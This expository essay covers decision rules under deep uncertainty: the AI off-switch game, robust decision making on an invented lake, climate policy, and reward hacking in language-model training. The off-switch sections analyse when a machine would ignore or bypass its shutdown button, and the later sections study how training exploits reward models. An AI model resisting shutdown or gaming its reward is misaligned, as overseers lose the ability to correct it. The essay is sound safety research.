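- Proposing the action and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if the person knows its value and vetoes it when it is harmful.

In the general proof, the action is worth *U* and switching off is worth 0, so an informed veto yields the larger of the two. That is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better on average than either if *U* could be positive or negative. The machine therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it is almost certain that the action is good.

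Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

If the person errs 40% of the time (*e* = 0.4), waiting is worth 2, no more than acting. More generally, if *p* is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is therefore better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, if the person is wrong less often than the machine would be. A machine that is 99% sure the action is good defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time, so its incentive to defer weakens as it learns.

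People would sometimes want a machine to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In other cases, a designer might be tempted to make the machine less confident than the evidence justifies. This strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, a machine must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone, though the car example shows that uncertainty is not sufficient.

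### Wrong priors and other decision rules

The argument assumes that the machine gives some probability to the true objective. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer's mistake violates this assumption. In one example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, each with probability one half. With probability 10%, a sign error makes the machine value the bad result at +54 instead of −50. In the 5% of cases where the error and the bad result coincide, the machine ignores every instruction, including an order to shut down. Since the best possible result is 2, the expected value for the person is at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, with or without a shutdown button.

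Carey finds that hard-coding a machine to obey the shutdown button raises the expected value to 0.9, but the problem returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down leads even a correct machine to shut itself down. Giving the machine the reward it would have received by continuing removes its reason to resist, but even a tiny gain from bypassing the button restores that reason. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) covers both dangers in its definition of the problem, which requires that a machine neither block its shutdown mechanism nor force its activation.

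Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified component, not on a complete and correct model of what people value. That seems right for an emergency switch, which must work when other parts have failed. The off-switch argument is still useful for ordinary operation, where a machine with a reasonable prior can gain from asking people.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the argument's other assumptions. An assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice, and believes its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth:

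0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε exceeds about 1.2%, Rob therefore books without asking. With ε at 2%, Rob would book whatever Alice answered. Neth argues that whether Rob is right to trust strong evidence over an unreliable answer depends on Rob's prior, and a good prior over people's preferences is presumably as hard to specify as a good reward function. A main reason for making the machine uncertain was to avoid having to specify such a function.

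Neth also points out that the argument relies on expected utility. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use sets of probabilities, sometimes prefer not to receive free information. Robust methods do both. Suppose the machine in the earlier example has only a range for the person's error rate, from 0 to 0.5. Waiting is worth 6 − 5 = 1 in the worst case, so a machine using maxmin expected utility acts at once, which is worth 2. Waiting would have been worth 3.5 at an error rate of 0.25.

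The objection fails if the person is never wrong, because an informed veto is then at least as good as acting or switching off in every scenario. The veto is therefore permissible under any decision rule that respects dominance. In practice, people make mistakes, and the choice of decision rule then matters. *Human Control* (2023) proves a guarantee for assistance games, but its conditions include the machine knowing everything the person observes and the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown, and few organisations could promise either.

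### Pessimistic rewards

Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, and the training can exploit the reward model's errors. A common precaution is to use several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for how much to distrust those answers.

Let *p* be the probability distribution of an answer's true reward *r*, for instance with equal weight on each model's score. An imaginary adversary replaces *p* with a worse distribution *Q*, but pays a penalty for moving away from *p*. The pessimistic reward is:

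*r̃* = min over *Q* of { E_Q[*r*] + β × D(*Q*‖*p*) }

D(*Q*‖*p*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*Q*/*p*) under *Q*. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. To find the minimum, let *Z* = E_p[exp(−*r*/β)] and define a distribution *Q*\* that shifts weight towards low rewards:

*Q*\*(*r*) = *p*(*r*) × exp(−*r*/β) / *Z*

Taking logarithms gives *r* = −β log(*Q*\*/*p*) − β log *Z*. Substituting this for *r*, the expression in braces becomes:

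β × D(*Q*‖*Q*\*) − β log *Z*

The second term doesn't depend on *Q*, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *Q* = *Q*\*. So:

*r̃* = −β log E_p[exp(−*r*/β)]

Suppose two equally credible models score one answer 10 and 0, and both score another answer 4. With β = 1, the first answer is worth −log((e⁻¹⁰ + 1)/2), or about 0.7, and the second is worth 4, so the system chooses the second even though the first has the higher average score. The first answer's value rises to 3.8 at β = 10 and 4.4 at β = 20, passing 4 at a β of about 12, where the system switches to the first answer. The formula approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero.

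Developers already use both these extremes. They also use a third rule, the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that this rule is exact if the rewards follow a normal distribution and the multiple is 1/(2β). Otherwise, it can be misleading. For example, the scores 10 and 0 have a variance of 25, so at β = 1 the rule gives 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, which is lower than either model's score.

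The mathematics does not require pessimism, since a Bayesian derivation in the same paper leads to β log E_p[exp(*r*/β)], which gives the disputed answer a value of about 9.3. The argument for the pessimistic version is that training favors answers with high scores, and so tends to find those that a model has overrated. But the pessimistic version gives no protection if all the models make the same mistake, because their scores will agree.

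### Pareto sets, weighted sums and the worst-off group

So far, the scores of 10 and 0 have been two estimates of the same quantity. Suppose instead that each reward model accurately predicts the ratings of a different group of people. The first group loves the answer and the second gets nothing from it. The pessimistic formula still gives 0.7, but using it now means making a judgement about how much the less satisfied group should count.

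A designer can begin without such a judgement by discarding dominated policies, this time comparing policies across groups instead of scenarios. The remaining policies are called Pareto optimal and form the Pareto set, which usually contains many policies.

A weighted-sum approach gives each group *i* a weight *wᵢ* and chooses the policy π that maximises Σ *wᵢ* × V(π, *rᵢ*). Grand-Clément shows that if the groups agree on the transition probabilities, this problem is an ordinary MDP whose reward is the weighted sum of the groups' rewards. Every Pareto optimal policy is then the solution for some set of positive weights. If the groups also disagree about the transition probabilities, the problem can be NP-hard even with two equally weighted groups.

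The result about weights relies on allowing policies that choose at random. Suppose three plans give two groups (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No plan dominates another, but no weights select the third, since its weighted average is always 4 and one of the first two always has a weighted average of at least 5. A coin toss between the first two would give each group 5 on average, more than the third plan gives either. If the town can build only one plan and considers a coin toss unacceptable, it can't use a weighted sum to select the third plan as a compromise.

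Maximising the value for the worst-off group does select the third plan if coin tosses are excluded. This is maximin with groups in place of scenarios. The same linear program solves it when the groups share transition probabilities. As with scenarios, this rule can score a policy equally with another that dominates it. Grand-Clément's proof suggests breaking such ties by choosing the policy with the highest total value across groups, which always gives a Pareto optimal policy.

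Adding up rewards and protecting the worst-off group both require comparing people. Doubling all the numbers one group reports doubles its influence on the sum. Adding a constant to those numbers does not change which option has the highest sum, but it can change which group counts as worst off. A designer who adds up rewards therefore has to compare the size of people's gains and losses, while one who protects the worst-off group has to compare how well off people are.

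### What social choice theorems rule out

One might hope to avoid such comparisons by using only each group's ranking of the options. Suppose three groups rank a town's flood plans as follows:

- Residents prefer A to B and B to C.
- The port prefers B to C and C to A.
- Farmers prefer C to A and A to B.

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, that its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person always determines the result.

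Arrow's theorem does not rule out weighted sums, because they use more information than rankings. John Harsanyi gave an argument for them in 1955. He proved that if each person and the group maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and the group never goes against a preference that everyone shares, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Critics reject the requirement that the group maximise expected utility. With equal weights, a sum is indifferent between giving 10 units to one group for certain and tossing a coin to decide which group gets them, but many people would consider the coin toss fairer.

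The comparison of groups with scenarios has limits. A common objection to Laplace's rule, which averages over scenarios, is that splitting one scenario into two changes the result, violating column duplication. But most would agree that two people with the same interests should count for more than one, so this violation is much less of a problem when adding up over people.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that if a method picks one option from people's rankings, at least three options can win, and no single person always decides the result, then someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. Methods for learning an uncertain objective usually treat people's answers as evidence about that objective. But when the objective is contested and people know how the system will use their answers, they may also choose answers to influence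 the result.

When people disagree about both probabilities and values, an algorithm that combines each separately can reject a plan that everyone wants. Suppose a plan gives the port 10 units if the sea rises fast and −20 if it rises slowly, and gives residents −20 if it rises fast and 10 if it rises slowly. The port puts the chance of a fast rise at 90%, and residents put it at 10%. Each group expects to gain 7, so both support the plan. But the total is −10 in either scenario, so an algorithm that combined the groups' probabilities into one estimate and added up their utilities would reject it. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that, under fairly weak conditions, any method that combines beliefs and values separately sometimes overrides a unanimous preference, unless it adopts one person's view.

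Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity, because it depends on the groups disagreeing about the facts. The port gains on average only if the chance of a fast rise is above two thirds, and residents gain only if it is below one third. If the groups reached the same estimate after seeing the evidence, at least one of them would oppose the plan. If they still disagreed, the town would have to decide whether unanimous support is enough to go ahead.

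## What simulations of many possible futures show

Theorems about robust policies apply only to problems that fit a particular mathematical form. Many planning models are too complicated to fit it, but a computer can still run them. An analyst enters a plan and a set of assumptions, and the program calculates what happens. Robust Decision Making (RDM), RAND's method of testing plans in many simulated futures, needs little more than a model that can be run this way. Researchers often try out such methods on an invented lake, whose model is small enough to describe in full.

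### The lake problem

A town beside a clear lake wants to attract farms and industry, which release phosphorus into the water. Some phosphorus also flows in naturally. Once the amount in the lake reaches a tipping point, the lake bed starts to release more, and the water may turn murky for good. The town has to decide how much pollution to allow each year without knowing where the tipping point is, and its citizens disagree about how much a clear lake matters compared with economic growth.

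Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, used this problem to compare several ways of choosing a plan. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise that adapts their analysis, sets out the model. If *X*ₜ is the phosphorus level in year *t* and *L*ₜ is the town's pollution, then:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = 0.2*X*ₜ + *L*ₜ + natural inflow (+ 0.25 if *X*ₜ has reached the tipping point)

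The natural inflow averages 0.1 a year, and the tipping point is between 0.3 and 0.9. Without pollution, a clear lake settles at about 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and a murky one at about 0.35/0.8 = 0.44. A murky lake therefore recovers once pollution stops if the tipping point is 0.8, but probably stays murky whatever the town does if the tipping point is 0.3.

Many later studies use a smoother equation, which the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues published in 1999:

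*X*ₜ₊₁ = *X*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *Y*ₜ + *X*ₜ^*q* / (1 + *X*ₜ^*q*) − *bX*ₜ

Here *a*ₜ is the town's pollution, *Y*ₜ is the natural inflow, *b* is the share of phosphorus the lake loses each year and *q* controls how sharply the lake bed starts to release it. Suppose *b* = 0.42, *q* = 2 and nothing flows in. A lake with a phosphorus level of 0.5 loses 0.21 a year and regains 0.20, so it slowly clears. At 0.6 it loses 0.25 and regains 0.26, so phosphorus builds up. The tipping point is about 0.54, but it would be about 0.21 if *b* were 0.2.

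### RDM step by step

An RDM analysis of the lake would go like this:

1. Frame the problem. The town and its analysts agree on the options (ways of limiting pollution), the uncertainties (such as *b* and the natural inflow), a model, and the measures of success (perhaps a clear lake and a minimum income).
2. Run each candidate plan in thousands of futures, each with its own value for every uncertain quantity. A common way to pick the values is to cut each range into as many equal slices as there are futures and use every slice once.
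3. Find the conditions in which each plan fails. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. Compare the trade-offs, for instance how much income the town would give up to avoid those failures.
5. Revise the plans and repeat the tests.

The first step, defining the problem, can be the hardest. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) applies RDM to the lake when the parties disagree about both what the problem is and how to solve it.

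To illustrate scenario discovery, suppose a plan fails in 2,000 of 10,000 futures. A common algorithm starts with all 10,000 and repeatedly removes a thin slice, such as the futures with the highest values of *b*, each time choosing the cut that most increases the share of failures among those left. It might end with 1,500 futures in which *b* is below 0.2 and the natural inflow is above 0.03, and the plan might fail in 1,200 of them. These two conditions cover 60% of all failures (their coverage), and 80% of the futures that meet them are failures (their density). A third condition might raise the density to 95% but lower the coverage to 45%. Lempert (2016) adds interpretability as a third aim, which favors fewer conditions because a town council could discuss two but would struggle to discuss ten.

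The revised plan is often adaptive. The town monitors something, such as the phosphorus level, and decides in advance on a trigger, the threshold at which the plan changes. It might allow moderate pollution now and commit to cutting it if phosphorus passes 0.3. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot, 2016) places RDM in a family of methods that use models in this exploratory way to design adaptive and robust plans. Another of these methods, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, maps out sequences of actions and the points at which planners would switch between them.

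### Robust, optimal and precautionary plans

Lempert and Collins's plans for the lake are adaptive. Each has a starting level of pollution, a maximum yearly increase and a safety margin below the estimated tipping point. The town updates its estimate of the tipping point every year, and its measurements become more accurate as the lake gets closer to it.

Suppose the town's best estimate of the tipping point is 0.8. The plan with the highest expected utility, Strategy A, starts at a pollution level of 0.31 and raises it by up to 0.027 a year. If the tipping point is really 0.3, the first year's pollution takes the lake to about 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435. The lake tips before the town can learn anything from monitoring it.

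ENGS 199.20 simulated Strategy A and a much more cautious plan, Strategy G, over 100 years. With the tipping point at 0.3, Strategy A had a discounted utility of −311 and Strategy G had −17, so choosing A meant a regret of 293. With the tipping point at 0.9, A had 15 and G had 7, so choosing G meant a regret of 8. These figures illustrate the method and are not Lempert and Collins's own, because the exercise could not reproduce all of their results and had to estimate Strategy G from a graph.

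One of Lempert and Collins's definitions of robustness combines the two regrets:

*V* = *z* × (regret if the best estimate is right) + (1 − *z*) × (regret in the worst case)

Here *z* is the town's confidence in its estimate, and a lower *V* is better. With the exercise's figures, *V* is 293 × (1 − *z*) for Strategy A and 8 × *z* for Strategy G. Strategy A is better only if the town is more than 97% confident that its estimate is right, which is odds of about 37 to 1.

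With only these two plans, the town must choose between boldness and great caution. A third plan with regrets of 4 and 20 would beat both at any odds between about 5 to 1 and 68 to 1. This fits Lempert and Collins's conclusion that robust plans may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. They compared three versions of robustness with expected utility and the precautionary principle, which advises against risking serious harm even when the evidence is uncertain. The three versions were giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably well in many futures, and keeping options open, and all three favoured similar plans. Lempert and Collins argue that robustness keeps the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings.

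### Many objectives

A single utility function hides the disagreement between citizens who want growth and those who want clear water. Many-objective robust decision making keeps their objectives separate. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random plans, keeps those that no other plan dominates, then combines and alters them to look for better ones. The resulting plans approximate the Pareto set, and analysts test them as in ordinary RDM.

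Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, gave the town five objectives: total utility, utility for today's inhabitants, utility for future inhabitants, a low average phosphorus level, and reliability in staying below the tipping point. The algorithm found 399 plans. Singh and colleagues compared some of them with the plan that maximises expected utility alone, using 10,000 futures drawn from each of nine probability distributions for the natural inflow.

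The expected-utility plan made the lake murky in 30,000 of the 90,000 futures, always before year 20. A compromise plan, chosen by applying maximin across the objectives, did so in two futures but had lower expected utility under the original distribution. Its expected utility was 62% of the way from the lowest to the highest among the 399 plans, while that of the expected-utility plan was slightly above the highest.

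The 30,000 failures were exactly the futures with the highest average inflow, and Singh and colleagues had optimised the expected-utility plan for a lower average. A planner who gave high inflows a realistic probability would probably have chosen a more cautious plan. The result is therefore better evidence against trusting a single distribution than against using expected utility.

Singh and colleagues also tightened the phosphorus requirement between two rounds of tests, after finding that every plan met it. RDM allows such revisions by design, but they let analysts adjust the standards until a favoured plan wins. The stakeholders were imaginary, and Singh and colleagues knew of no formal study of whether showing people such trade-offs changes their decisions.

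### Searching in one future or in fifty

Plans that an algorithm finds using one set of assumptions may do badly under others. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared three ways of searching for plans for the lake. The first used a single reference scenario. The second also searched separately in each of four scenarios where the first search's plans did badly. The third, many-objective robust optimisation, looked for plans that were robust across 50 scenarios at once.

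The town had four objectives: low peak pollution, high utility, reliability, and few abrupt changes in the pollution limit. Bartholomew and Kwakkel set a minimum standard for each and tested all the plans in the same 10,000 futures, varying *b*, *q*, the mean and spread of the natural inflow, and the discount factor. A plan's robustness on an objective was the share of futures in which it met the standard. For plans that fix every year's pollution in advance, the results were:

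| | One scenario | Five scenarios | Robust optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans found | 90 | 291 | 7 |
| Plans still undominated after pooling all three sets | 1 | 25 | 7 |
| Hypervolume, robustness | 0.044 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| Hypervolume, reference scenario | 0.283 | 0.268 | 0.053 |
| Evaluations of the lake model | 0.5 million | 2.5 million | 15 million |

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of plans dominates, so higher is better. By this measure, searching in five scenarios gave the best set for robustness and lost little in the reference scenario. But every plan from robust optimisation remained undominated, compared with fewer than one in ten from the five-scenario search. The five-scenario search had a larger hypervolume partly because it produced so many plans. Bartholomew and Kwakkel generally recommend using five scenarios as a practical compromise.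 They prefer robust optimisation only for fixed plans when robustness clearly matters most.

Adaptive plans did much better. A rule that sets pollution each year according to the state of the lake more than tripled the robustness hypervolume for all three searches. A rule applied only once every ten years more than doubled it for the second and third searches, but reduced it to 0.010 for the first. Adaptation apparently helps less when the designer has tuned the rule to a single future and the town can rarely adjust its pollution. Bartholomew and Kwakkel add that real infrastructure is more like the ten-year case, since building takes time and budgets limit when a town can act.

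### Why robustness metrics disagree

A metric combines a plan's results across futures into one number, and different metrics can rank the same plans differently. Suppose analysts run three plans in 100 futures. The tipping point is low in 10 futures, medium in 30 and high in 60. The utilities in this example are invented.

| Plan | Low | Middling | High | Worst | Average | Largest regret | Futures with at least 6 | Futures with at least 10 |
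|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 9 | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7.2 | 6 | 90% | 0% |
| Bold | −10 | 4 | 14 | −10 | 8.6 | 15 | 60% | 60% |

As with the flood plans, ranking by worst case, by average or by largest regret puts a different plan first each time. The moderate plan succeeds most often if success means a utility of at least 6, but the bold plan does if the threshold is 10, even though it is disastrous in one future out of ten.

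Bartholomew and Kwakkel attribute such differences to how much weight a metric gives to extreme futures, how it combines results, and whether it measures a plan's performance on its own or against the alternatives. The last choice matters because in some futures every plan fails. In Carpenter's equation with *b* = 0.2, *q* = 2 and a natural inflow of 0.02 a year, the lake turns murky even if the town releases nothing. A metric that counts successes records a failure for every plan in that future, while regret leaves out the shared loss and compares only what the town could have influenced.

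### Climate policy

In 2000, Robalino and Lempert published an early RDM analysis of whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as tax carbon. Under the policies they tested, the tax returned to its original level in a recession, and the subsidy ended if the technology's market share passed one threshold or failed to reach another in time. Their model had 30 uncertain parameters, and they used 1,611 futures that all matched economic data for 1950 to 2000 but differed up to tenfold in emissions by the middle of this century.

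The combination of tax and subsidy did better than the tax alone unless new technology spread easily or climate damage was small. Robalino and Lempert used an algorithm to search for plausible futures that would contradict this conclusion and found none. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, 2012) later added a climate tipping point to an economic model and found that more robust strategies spend more on cutting emissions in the near term.

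Varying the parameters of one model leaves its structure unchanged. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues combined published components into 100 different climate-economy models. The components covered population and economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They calculated the best emissions plan for each model, then tested all 100 plans in all 100 models.

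The plan that minimised the largest regret (the minimax regret plan) reached zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. A plan that maximised expected welfare, with equal weight on every model, took almost 30 years longer. Under the minimax regret plan, peak warming averaged 2.2°C and ranged from 1.8 to 2.6°C, depending on the model. Across all plans and models, peak warming averaged 2.6°C and reached as high as 5°C.

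Minimax regret favours fast emissions cuts because emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. When a plan erred by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, average regret was about four times as high if it emitted too much as if it emitted too little, and the largest regret was about 15 times as high. The highest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists disagree about whether it does, but minimax regret gives these models full weight however unlikely someone thinks they are.

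The plan with the lowest average regret also reached zero in 2050, which Rennels and colleagues take as a sign that the result doesn't depend on focusing on the worst case. But with equal weights, a plan's average regret is a fixed number minus its average welfare, so the plan with the lowest average regret should also be the one with the highest average welfare. The 30-year gap between them in the study must come from something else, such as the units used to measure regret or the limited list of 100 candidates. Until someone explains the gap, it is weak evidence that aversion to regret by itself justifies faster cuts.

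Rennels and colleagues also left out learning and climate tipping points, and used few alternative models of the cost of cutting emissions. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reports that including five interacting tipping points raised one model's initial estimate of the damage from an extra tonne of carbon nearly eightfold. Learning could favour either waiting for information or acting early to keep options open.

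### Good enough in most futures

Many RDM studies use robust satisficing, which favours the plan that does acceptably well in the most futures. Lempert and Collins, for example, count a regret of up to 12 as acceptable. In the ENGS 199.20 simulations, Strategy A's regret exceeds that limit if the tipping point is below 0.6, while Strategy G's never does.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether this rule is plausible only because it relies on hidden probabilities. Succeeding in 90% of futures sounds impressive mainly if those futures are more likely than the other 10%. The percentage also depends on how the analyst samples. Suppose plan P succeeds only if the lake loses more than a quarter of its phosphorus each year, and plan Q, which includes expensive dredging, succeeds only if it loses less. If an analyst samples the yearly fraction lost, *b*, evenly between 0.1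 and 0.45, P succeeds in 57% of futures and Q in 43%. If another analyst instead samples the average time that phosphorus stays in the lake, 1/*b*, evenly between 2.2 and 10 years, P succeeds in 23% and Q in 77%. The two analysts agree about what is possible, but their counts favour different plans, as can happen with Laplace's rule.

Defenders of RDM reply that analysts don't need to count futures if one plan succeeds wherever another does and in more futures besides. When they do need to count, they can introduce probabilities openly at the end. To choose between P and Q, the town doesn't need a full distribution for *b*, only a view on whether *b* is more likely to be above or below 0.25. If experts disagree even about that, the analysis has at least identified the disagreement that affects the choice.

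Another reply depends on whether RDM is a criterion that defines the right decision or a procedure that helps an organisation reach one. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* considers the first reading, to which the objection is much more damaging. A procedure can use rough counts to find a plan's weak points and leave the final choice to people. But if officials just pick the plan with the highest percentage, they are using that percentage as a criterion, and the way the analyst sampled the futures may decide the outcome.

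Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for good enough rather than look for the best plan while taking robustness into account. With a standard of 6, a fourth lake plan that scores 0, 8 and 12 in the three groups of futures would only tie with the moderate plan, even though it dominates that plan. A designer can break such ties by dominance, as with maximin. The better argument for satisficing is that people who can't agree on how much income a clear lake is worth may still agree on a minimum for income and a minimum for clarity. But the choice of minimums can favour one side, as the choice of weights can.

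### Futures that no model contains

Even with more computing power, simulations miss some possible futures. With 30 uncertain parameters and three values for each, there are about 200 trillion combinations, and Robalino and Lempert ran 1,611. A good sample can still reveal patterns among the factors in the model, but not the effects of factors the modellers left out. All 90,000 futures in Singh and colleagues' study had the same values of *b* and *q*, and therefore the same tipping point.

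*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) warns that running hundreds of scenarios can give the false impression that analysts have explored all the uncertainty. Solar power, now central to energy planning, was largely absent from energy models' projections around 2000. Some of the most important uncertainties may be impossible to express as parameters, and the paper recommends that analysts discuss these in words or at least acknowledge them.

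They also argue that modellers should look for explanations that people can test without the model. For the lake, one explanation is that Strategy A fails because a single year of pollution can push the water past a low tipping point before anyone has measured it. The town could check this against the history of neighbouring lakes, and an ecologist who has never seen the simulation could notice what it left out.

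## What training experiments with imperfect rewards show

Training experiments, unlike simulations of prewritten plans, show what a system learns when its designers reward it for a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Researchers have studied this closely in language models, whose designers want good answers but train for high scores from a reward model.

### How training exploits a reward model

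During training, a language model writes far more answers than people could rate. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a reward model to their choices. They usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

An answer that scores 2 points more than another should win 88% of comparisons.

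A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the language model to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each adjustment.

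An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network's estimate instead of the group average.

As training continues, the model's answers become less like those in the human comparisons used to train the reward model, so the reward model scores them less reliably. Developers measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, and often subtract a penalty for it from the reward.

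To detect over-optimisation, researchers track a second, more trusted reward, called the gold reward, that is not used to update the model. Leo Gao and coauthors published the best-known study in 2023. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) recounts that the proxy reward in that study kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Gao's team also fitted simple curves to the results. If a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, its gain in gold reward is roughly *d* × (α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the divergence from the starting model and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more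 comparison data generally raised the peak.

The gold reward in such experiments is usually another reward model, so it is also a proxy for what people want. Researchers can use it to find errors in the training reward, but not errors that both rewards share.

Early attempts to prevent over-optimisation used ensembles of reward models. In 2024, Thomas Coste and coauthors found that combining the models' scores pessimistically reduced the problem. Jacob Eisenstein and coauthors also found that ensembles help. But according to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein's team reported that using the lowest score can work less well than using the average when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar. Disagreement between models is also hard to measure when there are few of them. With five, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%.

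### Optimising over all correlated rewards

A designer may know only that the proxy roughly follows the true reward in ordinary operation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this knowledge into an uncertainty set. They start with a reference policy, such as the system's existing behaviour, and include in the set every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is ρ in the situations this policy encounters. They then look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across this set. In this setting, reward hacking means that a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

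To find the worst case, rescale the rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. Every reward function in the set then has the form:

*R* = ρ*R̂* + √(1 − ρ²) × *N*

Here *R̂* is the proxy, and *N* is an unknown part that is uncorrelated with *R̂* and also has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. *L* is how often the new policy visits a given situation and takes a given action there, divided by how often the reference policy does. The average of (*L* − 1)² under the reference policy is the chi-squared divergence, χ², which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy.

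If the new policy gains *G* in proxy reward, then *G*² of this divergence comes from shifting visits in proportion to the proxy. In the worst case, *N* is lowest where the rest of the shift has gone, so the guaranteed gain in true reward is:

ρ*G* − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − *G*²)

Suppose *G* = 1 and χ² = 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the policy gains at least 0.46, but with a correlation of 0.4, it could lose 0.52. There is no guarantee if the new policy enters situations that the reference policy never reaches, such as lava for a robot that has never encountered it, because the correlation doesn't cover rewards there.

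The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the reference policy and record the proxy's average and variance.
2. Run the current policy and rescale its proxy rewards.
3. Train a separate network to tell the two policies' actions apart, and use its output to estimate *L* and χ².
4. Adjust the policy with PPO to increase the guaranteed gain, then return to step 2.

Liu and colleagues compared this with occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO) in five environments. ORPO subtracts a penalty based on the whole divergence, including the part that the proxy explains. In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewards speed instead of short commutes. In a pandemic simulation, it leaves out political costs. In a diabetes simulation, it rewards low treatment costs instead of healthy blood sugar. In a grid world, an agent should water tomatoes but gets a bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the fifth environment,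 the proxy is a small reward model used in place of one more than 100 times larger.

| Environment | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood sugar | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
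| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, but earned less true reward in three of the five. It beat the reference policy in all five, while ORPO's policy did worse than the reference in the pandemic simulation. In the language model test, an ensemble of reward models reached only 16.1. Some of the improvement in the worst case came from estimating *L* more accurately. When Liu and colleagues gave ORPO's network the same longer training, ORPO's worst case in traffic improved from −19,600 to −13,500.

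The rescaled reference policy scores 0 under every reward function in the set. Every worst-case score in the table is negative, so a designer who followed maximin strictly would have kept the reference policy in all five environments. A perfect optimiser would not return a policy with a negative worst-case score, because it could choose the reference policy instead. The training therefore did not fully optimise its objective, although the policies it produced were useful.

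Designers also have to choose ρ without knowing the true correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. In the traffic simulation, the method prevented reward hacking only when ρ was 0.3 or 0.4, where the trained policy earned more true reward than the reference policy. At 0.1, 0.2 and every value tested from 0.5 to 0.8, it earned less.

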